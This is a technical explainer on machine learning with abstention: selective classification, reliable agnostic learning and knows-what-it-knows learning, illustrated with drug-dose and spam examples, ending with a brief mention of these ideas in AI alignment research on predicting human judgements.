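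In the overdose example, suppose again that half of all patients receive more than 400 mg. With a million records and δ = 5%, the margin 2σ is about 2.6 percentage points. Moving the threshold away from 400 mg adds an error for each patient whose dose lies in between, so the learner keeps the thresholds on either side that add errors on at most about 2.6% of patients. It therefore abstains on roughly the 5% of patients whose doses are closest to 400 mg. A threshold above 900 mg would be wrong about nearly half of all patients, so the learner discards it. All the thresholds it keeps predict that 950 mg will help, so the learner predicts this too and errs on every overdose.

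Abstaining even raises the error rate slightly among the patients for whom the learner predicts, from 1% to about 1.05%, because the best threshold was right about every patient on whom the learner abstains. The learner abstains when the data don't determine which hypothesis is best, and here that uncertainty is unrelated to where the best hypothesis is wrong.

A large majority can't replace unanimity in this guarantee. Wiener and El-Yaniv consider a best hypothesis that differs from all the others on a single rare input. The sample will probably not contain that input, and any vote on it will go against the best hypothesis.

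The learner can check whether an infinite set of hypotheses agrees on an input with a single comparison. It finds the lowest sample error among hypotheses that give the input the opposite label from f̂. If this is within 2σ of the minimum over all hypotheses, the learner has kept a hypothesis that disagrees with f̂ and must abstain. Wiener and El-Yaniv call the difference between the two error rates the "disbelief index". For linear classifiers on noisy data, computing it exactly is intractable in general, so their experiments approximate it with support vector machines, a standard method for fitting linear classifiers. The guarantee doesn't carry over to this approximation.

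The experiments used six medical datasets, with 500 repetitions of 100 training examples each. The usual method abstains on the inputs closest to the classifier's boundary. With linear classifiers, ranking inputs by disbelief index instead gave fewer errors at the same coverage on five datasets and no clear difference on the sixth. On the Pima diabetes data, the usual method's error rate never fell below 8%, however often it abstained, while the new method's fell steadily to zero.

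### How often the learner abstains

How often the learner abstains depends on how much the nearly best hypotheses disagree among themselves. Take all hypotheses that differ from the best one on at most a share r of inputs, and let Δ(r) be the share of inputs on which at least two of them disagree. The disagreement coefficient, which Steve Hanneke introduced for active learning, is the largest ratio of the two:

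θ(r₀) = sup Δ(r)/r over all r > r₀.

For thresholds, hypotheses within r of the best one can lie on either side of it, so they disagree on at most a 2r fraction of the inputs, and θ is at most 2. θ can be much larger. Suppose there are N equally likely points and each hypothesis assigns label 1 to exactly one of them. Any two hypotheses differ on just two points, but at every point some two of them disagree, so θ reaches N/2.

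Wiener and El-Yaniv's coverage bound also needs a noise assumption, the Bernstein condition. If a hypothesis has an error rate r above the minimum, its predictions must differ from the best hypothesis's on at most a fraction β₁r^β₂ of inputs, for some constants β₁ ≥ 1 and 0 < β₂ ≤ 1. This rules out hypotheses that are almost as good as the best one but make very different predictions. The abstention rate is then at most θβ₁(4σ)^β₂, which shrinks to zero as the sample grows if θ is finite.

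Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2019), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification, Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, drop this condition, objecting that it presupposes a single best hypothesis. The condition follows from a standard assumption about noise, but only if the best possible rule is in the class, which misspecification rules out.

Their argument needs only the fact that when two hypotheses give different labels, one of them must be wrong. Two hypotheses can therefore differ on at most the sum of their error rates. Every hypothesis the learner keeps has an error rate close to R*, the error rate of the best one, so it differs from the best one on little more than 2R* of the inputs. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv's 2017 preprint has explicit constants. With probability at least 1 − δ, the abstention rate is at most θ(R₀) · R₀, where

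R₀ = 2R* + 11A/m + 6√(AR*/m) and A = 4d ln(16em/(dδ)).

The bound applies to ILESS, an improved algorithm that uses a narrower margin when the best hypothesis makes few errors. In the overdose example, with R* = 1% and a million records, the bound is about 5.3%. But with the narrower margin, the learner would abstain on well under 1% of patients, all with doses close to 400 mg, and it would still be wrong about every overdose.

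As the sample grows, the bound approaches 2θR* instead of zero. Some of this abstention can be unavoidable. In Gelbhart and El-Yaniv's example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the label is always 0. There are two hypotheses. One wrongly gives label 1 to the lowest 1% of inputs, and the other wrongly gives it to the highest 1%. They are equally good, but no sample can rule out that one is slightly better. A pointwise-competitive learner must therefore abstain on the 2% of inputs where they disagree, however large the sample.

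Without the Bernstein condition, the bound is useless when the labels are very noisy. If the correct threshold is in the class but a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, R* is 25% and the bound exceeds 100%. The older bound still works in this case because the Bernstein condition holds. Each disagreement with the correct threshold adds half an error on average, so β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 1. The abstention rate is then at most about 21% with a million examples and 2.3% with 100 million.

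Gelbhart and El-Yaniv also prove a converse. If, in the realizable case, some pointwise-competitive learner has an abstention rate that falls as 1/m, up to logarithmic factors, then the disagreement coefficient grows at most logarithmically as r₀ shrinks. This is because when a hypothesis close to the best one fits the same sample, either could be the best, so the learner has to abstain wherever they differ.

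The same condition determines how many labels an active learner can save by requesting them only where its remaining hypotheses disagree. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the learner needs about R* × m labels for a stream of m inputs, so the number of labels grows in proportion to the length of the stream unless R* is zero. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's active learner avoids this limit by abstaining in its final predictions, with a fixed penalty for each abstention.

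The remaining errors are those of the best hypothesis, so removing them means adding a better hypothesis to the class. Wiener and El-Yaniv point out that a pointwise-competitive learner can't overfit, however rich its class, although it may abstain on everything. In the overdose example, a richer class leads to few abstentions. Suppose each hypothesis predicts improvement between a lower and an upper dose. The VC dimension is then 2, the disagreement coefficient is at most 4, and the interval from 400 to 900 mg is always right if the records contain no mistakes. With a million records, the learner abstains on at most about 0.7% of patients and, with 95% probability, makes no errors on the rest. But this works only if someone suspected that high doses might be harmful and included an upper limit in the hypotheses.

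## Reliable agnostic learning, which nearly eliminates one kind of error

Even with thresholds alone, a learner can avoid most of the errors on overdoses if it stops trying to match the best threshold. Telling a patient that a harmful dose will help is worse than withholding a useful one, and a spam filter does more damage by discarding a genuine message than by letting some spam through. In *Reliable Agnostic Learning*, Kalai, Kanade and Mansour require the learner to make almost no errors of the worse kind, however badly the hypothesis class fits the data, but accept many errors of the other kind.

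### Positive, negative and full reliability

The learner again receives independent labelled examples from one distribution, and we assume nothing about where the labels come from. A false positive is a prediction of 1 when the label y is 0, and a false negative is a prediction of 0 when y is 1. For a hypothesis c, the two error rates are

false₊(c) = P[c(x) = 1 and y = 0]

false₋(c) = P[c(x) = 0 and y = 1].

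Both are shares of all inputs, and they add up to the total error rate. Let C₊ be the set of hypotheses in the class C that have no false positives at all. A positive-reliable learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a hypothesis h with

false₊(h) ≤ ε

false₋(h) ≤ ε + the smallest false₋(c) of any c in C₊.

In ordinary agnostic learning, the learner may make more errors when the hypothesis class is poor, but here the first bound limits false positives to ε for any data. This is possible because predicting 0 for every input produces no false positives. Only the second bound involves a comparator, which must come from C₊. The hypothesis with the fewest errors overall is excluded if any of them are false positives. Kalai, Kanade and Mansour include the rule "always 0" in the class, so C₊ is never empty.

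Most positive predictions can be wrong even when the false-positive rate is low. If h predicts 1 on only 1% of inputs and ε is 1%, all of those predictions could be wrong.

Negative-reliable learning swaps the roles of the two kinds of error, so it nearly eliminates false negatives. Kanade and Thaler's *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (2014) gives the example of detecting failures in an electric network, where missing a failure may be very harmful.

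Fully reliable learning limits the total rate of false positives and false negatives to ε, so the learner must be able to abstain by outputting "?". Its comparator is a pair of hypotheses, c₊ with no false positives and c₋ with no false negatives. The pair gives a label where the two agree and "?" where they differ. The pair never errs, because c₊ is right when it predicts 1 and c₋ is right when it predicts 0. The share of inputs the learner labels correctly must come within ε of the best pair's.

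A positive-reliable and a negative-reliable learner are enough to build a fully reliable one. Run each with tolerance ε/4 to get h₊ and h₋, then output their common label where they agree and "?" elsewhere. A wrong 1 is a false positive of h₊, and a wrong 0 is a false negative of h₋, so the combination errs on at most ε/2 of inputs. Where the two disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. The share of inputs without a correct answer is therefore at most the sum of their error rates, which is at most

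false₋(c₊) + false₊(c₋) + ε.

The first two terms add up to the abstention rate of the best pair, since that pair abstains exactly where one of its members is wrong.

### Learning a disjunction

Positive-reliable learning is very simple for some classes. Suppose each message has n yes-or-no features, and each hypothesis is a disjunction, which labels a message as spam if at least one condition on its list holds. Each condition requires a feature to be present or absent.

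Kanade and Thaler's algorithm starts with all 2n conditions on the list and ignores the spam in the sample. For each legitimate message, it deletes every condition that the message satisfies. For example, suppose the features are whether a message mentions a prize, mentions an invoice and comes from a known contact. A legitimate message from a contact mentions an invoice but no prize, so the algorithm deletes "no prize", "invoice" and "contact". A second legitimate message comes from a stranger and mentions neither, so the algorithm deletes "no invoice" and "not a contact", leaving only "prize".

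A disjunction without false positives can't contain any of the deleted conditions, because each of them would mark a legitimate message as spam. The learner's list therefore includes every condition of the best positive-reliable disjunction and catches all the spam that disjunction catches. The list has no false positives on the sample, and with a sample size of order n/ε², it has few on new messages. This holds whatever pattern the spam follows, though the learner misses any spam it can't describe without false positives.

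The same idea works for thresholds. The learner puts its threshold at the highest input labeled 0 in the sample. This is never above the best positive-reliable threshold, so the learner misses no more positives than that threshold does. With 10,000 examples, its false-positive rate is below 0.03% with 95% probability, by much the same argument that limited abstentions for thresholds.

For negative reliability, the learner sets the threshold at the lowest input with label 1. The combined learner predicts 0 below the lowest positive example, 1 above the highest negative example and "?" in between. If some threshold is correct, it predicts exactly where all thresholds in the version space agree. If no threshold is correct, the lowest positive example can lie far below the highest negative one, and the learner abstains on everything between them.

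### A threshold with one exceptional strip

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1]. Labels are 1 above 0.6 and 0 below it, except in the strip from 0.98 to 0.99, where they are also 0. The hypotheses are thresholds that predict 1 above some point and 0 below it. The best threshold is 0.6, which errs only on the strip, or 1% of inputs.

These errors are false positives, so the threshold at 0.6 isn't in C₊. To avoid false positives, a threshold must be at 0.99 or higher. The best of these, at 0.99, misses all the positives between 0.6 and 0.98, which are 38% of inputs. The best negative-reliable threshold is still the one at 0.6, which has no false negatives. These two thresholds form the best fully reliable pair, which predicts 0 on the lowest 60% of inputs and 1 on the highest 1%. It abstains on the 39% in between, which is 39 times as many inputs as the best threshold gets wrong.

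The rates of misses and abstentions depend on where the strip lies. If it ran from 0.61 to 0.62, the best positive-reliable threshold would be 0.62 and would miss only 1% of inputs, and the best pair would abstain on 2%. Using a class of intervals also helps, as in the overdose example. With the original strip, the best positive-reliable interval misses only the 1% of inputs above 0.99.

The tolerance ε can change the result abruptly. If ε is at least 1%, the threshold at 0.6 satisfies both bounds, so the learner can get every input in the strip wrong and still meet its guarantee. If ε is 0.9%, every threshold up to 0.98 has too many false positives, so a learner that outputs a threshold must go beyond 0.98 and miss 38% of inputs. Choosing ε therefore requires some idea of how common the dangerous exceptions are.

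In the overdose example, the exception is at the top of the range. Every threshold that predicts improvement for anyone predicts it for the highest doses, so the only positive-reliable hypothesis is "never predict improvement". The best fully reliable pair predicts no improvement up to 400 mg and abstains on the half of patients above that dose. If ε is 0.1%, the learner errs on at most 0.1% of patients. It is therefore wrong about at most a tenth of those who take an overdose, whereas the selective learners that matched the best threshold were wrong about all of them. However, the reliable learner also refers nearly all of the 49% of patients whom the drug would have helped.

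### Random label noise

Suppose a clerk records each label in the strip example wrongly with probability 1%, independently. Any threshold below 1 predicts 1 on some range of inputs, and about 1% of the positives in that range now carry the label 0. Every such threshold therefore has false positives, so C₊ contains only "always 0", which misses every recorded positive, about 39.2% of inputs. Similarly, the only hypothesis without false negatives is "always 1". The best fully reliable pair is now these two constants, which never agree, so its abstention rate rises from 39% to 100%.

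If no hypothesis in the class avoids false positives, the definition no longer requires anything useful. Diakonikolas, Ren and Zarifis (2024) point out in *Reliable Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* that the learner can then satisfy the definition by giving the negative label every time. A fully reliable learner can answer "?" every time.

The simple threshold learner comes close to this. In 10,000 noisy records, the lowest recorded positive is at about 0.01 on average and the highest recorded negative is at about 0.99 or higher, so the learner abstains on about 98% of inputs. The disjunction learner is just as fragile, because one spam message filed as legitimate permanently deletes every condition that message satisfies.

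In the weighted-vote results, random label noise was the mildest departure from the class, and a missing hypothesis was much worse. Reliable learning reverses that order, because the learner stays safe when the class lacks the right hypothesis, but a little noise across all inputs leaves it no useful hypothesis to match.

A version that Kalai, Kanade and Mansour call tolerant reliability lets the comparator make some errors. The user sets limits τ₊ and τ₋, and the learner competes with the most accurate pair whose false-positive and false-negative rates stay within them. The learner's own rates may exceed the limits by at most ε. With 1% noise, τ₊ = 0.5% and τ₋ = 1%, the best pair in the strip example predicts 0 up to about 0.6 and 1 above about 0.985, so it abstains on about 38% of inputs. But if τ₊ is 1.5%, the threshold at 0.6 is within the limits again, because its false-positive rate,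 from the strip and the noise together, is about 1.4%. The best pair then never abstains and gets the strip wrong. The learner can't choose the limits itself, and they have to allow for the noise but exclude pairs that get the strip wrong.

### Reliable learning by relabelling

For most classes, the hard part is computation. A few thousand examples may contain enough information, but finding a suitable hypothesis can take far too long.

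Kalai, Kanade and Mansour show that any efficient agnostic learner can be turned into a reliable one. Leave every label 0 as it is, and keep each label 1 only with probability ½ + ε/4, changing it to 0 otherwise. Then run the agnostic learner on the new labels. A hypothesis that predicts 1 on an original negative is always wrong there. On an original positive, its prediction hardly matters, because the new label is almost a coin flip. Up to a constant that is the same for all hypotheses, the error rate on the new labels is

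false₊(h) + (ε/2) · false₋(h).

In effect, each false positive costs 2/ε times as much as a false negative. If the agnostic learner comes within ε²/2 of the best hypothesis on the new labels, both reliability bounds follow. To see this, compare h with the best positive-reliable hypothesis, whose false-negative rate we call opt₊:

false₊(h) + (ε/2) · false₋(h) ≤ (ε/2) · opt₊ + ε²/2.

Dropping the first term and dividing by ε/2 gives false₋(h) ≤ opt₊ + ε. Dropping the second term instead gives false₊(h) ≤ ε/2 + ε²/2, which is at most ε.

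In the strip example with ε = 1%, a false positive counts 200 times as much as a false negative. The threshold at 0.6 then has a weighted error of 0.01 and the one at 0.99 has a weighted error of 0.0019, so the learner chooses the second. At ε = 10%, the weighted errors are 0.01 and 0.019, so it chooses 0.6. The drawback is that the agnostic learner must be very accurate, coming within 0.005% of the best hypothesis for ε = 1%. The number of examples typically grows as one over the square of this margin, so the learner needs roughly 400 million examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

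### Where reliable learning is easier

Reliable learning is therefore no harder than agnostic learning, apart from this loss of accuracy, and for some classes it seems to be much easier. One such class is majorities, where each hypothesis takes a majority vote over some subset of n yes-or-no features. Kanade and Thaler give a fully reliable learner for this class that runs in time 2^√n, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. When they wrote, no agnostic algorithm was known to run in time 2^o(n), where the exponent grows more slowly than n. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, learning with 100 features would take about a thousand steps in time 2^√n and about 10³⁰ in time 2^n.

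Their method replaces each hypothesis with a polynomial in the features, where a positive value means label 1 and a negative value means label 0. The standard agnostic method needs a polynomial that is close to 1 on positive examples and close to −1 on negative ones. For positive reliability, the polynomial must still be close to −1 on negative examples, but it can be arbitrarily large on positive ones. Polynomials of degree about √n can do this for majorities. The learner finds one by linear programming, requiring a value near −1 on every negative example and penalizing positive examples whose value falls below 1.

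This method doesn't extend to all linear classifiers, also called halfspaces because each predicts 1 on one side of a plane. Kanade and Thaler show that some halfspaces need a polynomial of degree proportional to n.

Diakonikolas and colleagues have a much faster algorithm for inputs that follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. Agnostic learning of halfspaces takes time d^O(1/ε²) for such inputs, and strong evidence suggests that no algorithm can do substantially better. For reliable learning, the exponent of d falls to the order of log(1/α), where α is the share of inputs on the smaller side of the best positive-reliable halfspace. With ε = 1% and α = 10%, 1/ε² is 10,000 and log(1/α) is about 2.3. The running time also includes a factor that depends only on ε and α. For fixed α, this factor grows faster than any power of 1/ε but more slowly than an exponential.

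The algorithm relies on every example with label 0 lying on the negative side of the target halfspace. Examples with label 1 can lie on either side, so they are less informative. The algorithm averages products of the coordinates of the 0-labelled examples to find a small set of promising directions, then moves its current guess along one chosen at random. It can't easily check whether a single move helped, so it repeats the whole process until one run is very likely to have come close to the target. Diakonikolas and colleagues also prove that algorithms which use the data only through estimated averages need time at least d^Ω(log(1/α)) when ε is below α/2.

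### Conjunctions and shifted data

Conjunctions, which predict 1 only if every condition on a list holds, remain difficult to learn reliably. They are easy to learn in the realizable case, but Kalai and Kanade (2021) note in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that an efficient reliable learner for conjunctions would also learn DNF formulas, which are disjunctions of conjunctions, in the realizable case. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) still described this as a long-standing open problem. The simple deletion algorithm handles positive-reliable disjunctions, and negating a disjunction gives a conjunction, so the difficulty lies in avoiding the opposite kind of error.

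Kalai and Kanade's main result is that an efficient reliable learner exists exactly when there is an efficient algorithm for learning across two populations. For example, a hospital may have labelled records of its past patients but only unlabelled data on new patients from a different population. The labels in both groups follow the same hypothesis in the class. The learner may err on at most a fraction ε of the new population and abstain on at most a fraction ε of patients like the old ones.

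The hospital can solve its problem with a reliable learner by first training an ordinary classifier on the old records. Among patients for whom the classifier predicts 0, it relabels the old ones 0 and the new ones 1, then runs a positive-reliable learner on these labels. The inputs this learner marks 1 include few old patients, so the hospital can abstain on them and still make predictions for most patients like the old ones. The correct hypothesis is a good solution to the relabelled problem, since it gives 0 to nearly all the old patients in the group and 1 to exactly those new patients about whom the classifier is wrong. By repeating this step, and doing the same where the classifier predicts 1, the hospital abstains on nearly all the errors. This reduction needs a correct hypothesis for the original labels, even though the reliable learner inside it does not.

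Klivans and colleagues show that the task is no easier if the learner only has to accept or reject the new population as a whole. Halfspaces are hard to learn in both versions, but a learner can learn them efficiently if it can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the new population.

### Comparators that make errors

Noise makes the strict comparator useless, so recent work compares the learner with halfspaces that may have false positives. Huang and Juba (2025), in *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Conditional Classification With Halfspaces*, look for a classifier and a region in which to use it, and the learner abstains elsewhere. They measure the error rate within the region, so abstaining often doesn't in itself lower it. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time for Gaussian inputs and regions bounded by a plane through the centre of the distribution, which contain half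 of the inputs. If the best pair has error rate opt within its region, the learner's error rate is of order √opt, up to logarithmic factors. For example, if the optimal error rate is 0.01%, the learner's is about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

A second paper, *Personalized Prediction By Learning Halfspace Reference Classes Under Well-Behaved Distribution* (Huang and Juba, 2025), requires the region to contain a particular individual, such as the patient the doctor is treating. Its guarantee covers a broader family of input distributions, but the error bound rises to the order of opt^(1/4), so an opt of 0.01% gives a bound of about 10%. The experiments used standard medical datasets and classifiers with very few features. Choosing a separate region and classifier for each patient was generally much more accurate than using one classifier for everyone.

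Polynomial-time algorithms probably can't come much closer to opt in general. Huang and Juba (2026) prove in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* that, for any c > 0, no such algorithm can always get within 1/(log d)^(½+c) of the best halfspace through the centre. They assume that the learning-with-errors problem, a standard basis for cryptography, takes nearly exponential time to solve. The proof divides the input space into thin parallel bands along a secret direction and makes the label depend, with some noise, on the position within a band. One halfspace is right slightly more than half the time when it predicts 1. A learner that came close to matching it could distinguish these labels from coin flips, and so solve the learning-with-errors problem.

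This doesn't conflict with the faster algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues. In the hard cases, even the best halfspace is wrong on nearly half of its positive predictions. Under the original definition, no halfspace would qualify as a comparator, and a learner that always predicts 0 would meet the guarantee.

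## Knows-what-it-knows learning, which allows no wrong predictions

Most guarantees for selective classification and reliable learning require new inputs to come from the same distribution as the sample. That assumption fails when a learner's own decisions determine what it sees next. For example, a robot that always takes the same corridor never collects data about the others. Strehl and Littman's *Online Linear Regression and Its Application to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* coined the term KWIK ("know what it knows") for learners that can tell in such settings whether a prediction is accurate enough to use. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) turned the idea into a general framework, and Li, Littman and colleagues expanded it in a 2011 journal article with the same title.

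### The definition

The learner starts with a hypothesis class H, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The environment picks a target function h* from H and then presents inputs one at a time. It can choose them in any order and can react to what the learner has done so far. For each input x, the learner outputs either a prediction ŷ or "I don't know". With probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run, every prediction must satisfy

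|ŷ − h*(x)| ≤ ε.

A run fails if even one prediction falls outside this range. The total number of abstentions must also stay below a limit B(ε, δ) that does not depend on the length of the run. Ideally, B grows only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe the class.

The learner receives information only after it abstains. It then receives either the exact value h*(x) or a noisy observation whose average is h*(x).

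Li and colleagues assume that the target function h* is in the hypothesis class H. If it isn't, they still want the limit on abstentions to hold, but they no longer require accurate predictions. A KWIK learner with the wrong hypothesis class can therefore abstain only a limited number of times, and the framework does not limit its errors on the other inputs.

### Enumeration

The simplest KWIK learner for a finite class is the enumeration algorithm, which applies the unanimity rule from selective classification to one input at a time. After each abstention, it receives the correct output and removes every hypothesis that gave a different one.

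As before, every prediction is correct if the class contains h*. The algorithm abstains only when at least two surviving hypotheses give different outputs. The correct output contradicts at least one of them, so each abstention removes at least one hypothesis. Once a single hypothesis remains, the algorithm never abstains again, so it abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar that has n regular patrons. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner doesn't know who they are and must predict from the list of people in the bar whether a fight will break out. If the learner abstains and a fight breaks out, the instigator must be present and the peacemaker absent, which rules out many pairs at once. With 20 patrons there are 20 × 19 = 380 pairs, so the learner abstains at most 379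 times.

A learner could instead memorize the outcome for each group of patrons, abstaining once per group. This might take 2²⁰ abstentions, or about a million, but it requires no assumption about why fights happen.

Memorization does much better in the drug example. If the drug comes in only 1,000 doses and patients on the same dose always respond alike, memorization abstains at most 1,000 times. It also gives the right answer for overdoses, because it never infers the effect of one dose from another. Enumeration over the 1,000 thresholds can abstain 999 times if the doses arrive in the worst order, which is hardly fewer than memorization. In a better order, one patient who improves on 400.5 mg and one who doesn't on 399.5 mg are enough to identify the threshold at 400, but the learner will then be wrong about every overdose.

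When there are only two possible labels, the enumeration algorithm can't detect that its hypothesis class is wrong. It receives a label only when some surviving hypotheses predict 0 and others predict 1, so at least one hypothesis survives whichever label appears. Suppose the first patient takes 950.5 mg. The learner abstains, observes that the patient got worse and keeps only the thresholds from 951 mg upwards. These all predict that a dose between 400 and 900 mg won't help. The learner therefore makes a wrong prediction for every patient who takes such a dose, and never receives a label that would correct it.

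### The gap from mistake bounds

Requiring every prediction to be right can make an easy problem extremely hard. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show this in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, using the class of hypotheses that each label exactly one n-bit string 1 and every other string 0. A learner that is allowed one mistake can predict 0 until it is wrong, and that mistake reveals the string labelled 1.

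When exactly one n-bit input is positive, a KWIK learner has to abstain on each new input until it finds the positive one or only one input is left, so in the worst case it abstains 2^n − 1 times. With 30-bit inputs, it can abstain more than a billion times to avoid one mistake.

There is a similar gap for conjunctions. Li and colleagues note that a learner that guesses 0 when uncertain makes at most n + 1 mistakes on conjunctions of n yes-or-no variables, while a KWIK learner may have to abstain on the order of 2^(n/2) times. With 40 variables, this is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million abstentions.

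Sayedi and colleagues also give a condition under which no learner can improve on the |H| − 1 abstentions of enumeration. The condition is that every set of two or more hypotheses has an input on which exactly one of them disagrees with the rest. An adversary can present that input and announce the majority's label, so each abstention eliminates only one hypothesis. Thresholds meet this condition, as do hypotheses with a single positive input.

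The same difficulty affects any class flexible enough to include isolated exceptions. Suppose that for every input, the class contains a rule that matches the correct one everywhere except on that input. The learner then has to abstain on every input it hasn't seen, because the data can't rule out an exception there. Sayedi and colleagues conclude that KWIK learners can solve very few problems effectively, so they relax the model to allow a few mistakes.

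### Learning the bias of a coin

KWIK's assumption that the class contains the target can hold even when labels are random, because the target can be a probability. For example, if a coin comes up heads with an unknown probability p, the learner has to state p to within ε but doesn't have to predict individual flips.

It says "I don't know" for the first T flips and then always predicts the share of heads it has seen. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this share is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Tε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

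T = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With δ = 5%, the learner abstains 738 times for an accuracy of 5 percentage points and about 18,400 times for an accuracy of 1 percentage point.

The hypotheses must therefore predict probabilities if a clerk records 1% of outcomes wrongly. The correct hypothesis gives a 1% chance of recorded improvement at doses up to 400 mg and a 99% chance at higher doses. One surprising record no longer disproves a hypothesis, so enumeration needs a less strict rule for eliminating them.

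Li and colleagues compare hypotheses by their squared errors. Given two hypotheses, one of which is correct, the learner predicts the midpoint of their predictions when these differ by at most ε. Otherwise it abstains and adds each hypothesis's squared error on the observed label to that hypothesis's total. After (8/ε²) ln(3/δ) abstentions, it discards the hypothesis with the larger total. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, this takes about 3,300 abstentions. For k hypotheses, the number is of order (k/ε²) ln(k/δ).

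### Linear regression

Infinite classes can also be KWIK-learnable. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that repeatedly travels through a network of roads and wants to find the lowest-cost of three paths. Each road's cost is a weighted sum of its three known features. The weights are 1, 2 and 0, but the agent doesn't know them.

The agent first takes the middle path and learns that a road with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with [1, 0, 0] costs 1. An ordinary regression might fit these data with the weights 1, 1 and 1, which give estimated costs of 14 for the top path, 13 for the middle and 14 for the bottom. The agent then takes the middle path forever. Its estimate for that path is correct, so it never discovers that the top path costs only 12.

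A KWIK learner instead works out which costs follow from the data. The bottom path contains a road with features [0, 1, 1], which equal [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0]. That road must cost 3 − 1 = 2 under any weights that fit the data, so the bottom path costs 14. The top path contains roads with features [0, 0, 1], which no combination of the observed roads' features can produce, so the learner outputs "I don't know". If the agent provisionally treats this unknown cost as zero, it tries the top path next and finds that this path is the cheapest.

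In noiseless linear regression, the learner abstains only when the new feature vector is not a linear combination of those it has already abstained on. With n features, this can happen at most n times.

With noise, the learner also has to judge whether it has enough data in a given direction. Strehl and Littman gave the first algorithm for this, with a bound of order n³/ε⁴ up to logarithmic factors. Walsh, Szita and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression*, reduced the bound to order n/ε⁴ with a simpler method. They assume that each input vector x has length at most 1, and they compute the matrix

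Q = (I + x₁x₁ᵀ + … + x_t x_tᵀ)⁻¹

from the t inputs on which the learner has abstained. The learner predicts if the length of Qx is below a threshold α and abstains otherwise. For instance, if it has abstained k times on one vector of length 1 and on nothing else, then Qx for that vector has length 1/(1 + k). It therefore stops abstaining on this vector after roughly 1/α observations.

Walsh and colleagues bound the number of abstentions by tracking the trace of Q, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace starts at n and is always positive. Each abstention lowers it by at least half the squared length of Qx, which is at least α²/2, so there are fewer than 2n/α² abstentions. Accurate predictions require α to be of order ε², up to logarithmic factors, which gives the bound of n/ε⁴.

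With 10 features and ε = 0.1, the older bound is about 10 million and the newer one about 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Balsubramani cites a bound of order n/ε², or about 1,000 here, for an environment that fixes all the inputs in advance instead of reacting to the learner.

However, the length of Qx depends only on the inputs, so the learner abstains equally often whether or not a linear function fits the outputs. Suppose it models a drug's benefit as proportional to the dose, and all the early patients take 950 mg and get worse. After enough of these patients, it also predicts for a patient on 500 mg instead of abstaining. It predicts about half as much harm, although this dose helps.

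### Exploration in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions that move it between states, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. If it doesn't know where its actions lead, it has to learn this while acting. The inputs to its learner are the states it visits and the actions it takes, which change as its behavior changes, so a guarantee for one fixed input distribution is not enough. A mistake bound doesn't help either, because it doesn't show which predictions to distrust, and the agent may never visit the states where its model is wrong.

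Li and colleagues built their framework to capture what several successful exploration algorithms had in common. One of these is Rmax, by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz. It separately estimates the probability of moving from each state to each other state, or staying put, under each action. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 400 probabilities to estimate. An action in a given state is "known" once the agent has estimated its transition probabilities accurately, and "unknown" until then.

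The agent plans as if every unknown action led to the highest possible reward. If its plan is likely to reach an unknown action, it soon gains an observation there, and the KWIK bound limits how often this can happen. If the plan almost always stays among known actions, the agent predicts its results accurately, and no other plan can be much better because the agent has already assumed the best about every unknown action. The number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than the best policy is therefore at most polynomial.

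Strehl and Littman used their regression algorithm in the same way as the coin learner, but for continuous states, where the next state is a linear function of known features plus noise. Walsh and colleagues used their own regression algorithm to learn rewards, and tested it on a simulated stock-trading task with 20 runs of 250 steps each. The agents that combined this algorithm with optimism about unknown rewards learned fastest. An agent that used ordinary regression and explored by taking occasional random actions failed to find the correct model. Another agent, which learned a separate reward for every situation, took far longer than the regression-based agents that succeeded.

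This kind of exploration assumes that trying unknown actions is safe. If no patient has ever taken 950 mg, an Rmax agent treats this dose as having the best possible effect and so prescribes it. The guarantee limits the number of bad steps but not how much damage each one can do. It also compares the agent with the best policy from its current state, so if a robot drives off a cliff and no later action makes any difference, none of its later steps count as suboptimal.

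The KWIK learner itself doesn't require such experiments. When it outputs "I don't know", a system can also leave the decision to a person. Li and colleagues suggest that explicit statements of certainty could be useful for decisions where mistakes have serious consequences.

### Predicting human judgements

Some AI alignment researchers have considered KWIK learning for this purpose. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes eight areas of research on keeping capable AI systems aligned with their operators' interests. MIRI's talk on the agenda, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), lists KWIK learning under "inductive ambiguity identification", the problem of recognizing cases that the training data leave open.

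Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, an online explanatory article, describes a use for KWIK learning in which an AI system predicts how a human would answer yes-or-no questions and asks the human whenever its prediction might be unreliable. The article argues that most standard guarantees are too weak for high-stakes decisions, where new questions may not resemble the training data and a single wrong prediction could be catastrophic. Active learning also reduces the number of questions the human must answer, but a learner that chooses its own questions may pick strange and uninformative ones, whereas a KWIK learner asks only about questions that come up.

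In Arbital's illustration, the learner consults 100 experts, each of which gives a probability for the human's answer. If the predictions of all the experts that have done well so far lie within ε of each other, the learner uses one of them. Otherwise it asks the human, then rewards or penalizes the experts according to their predictions.

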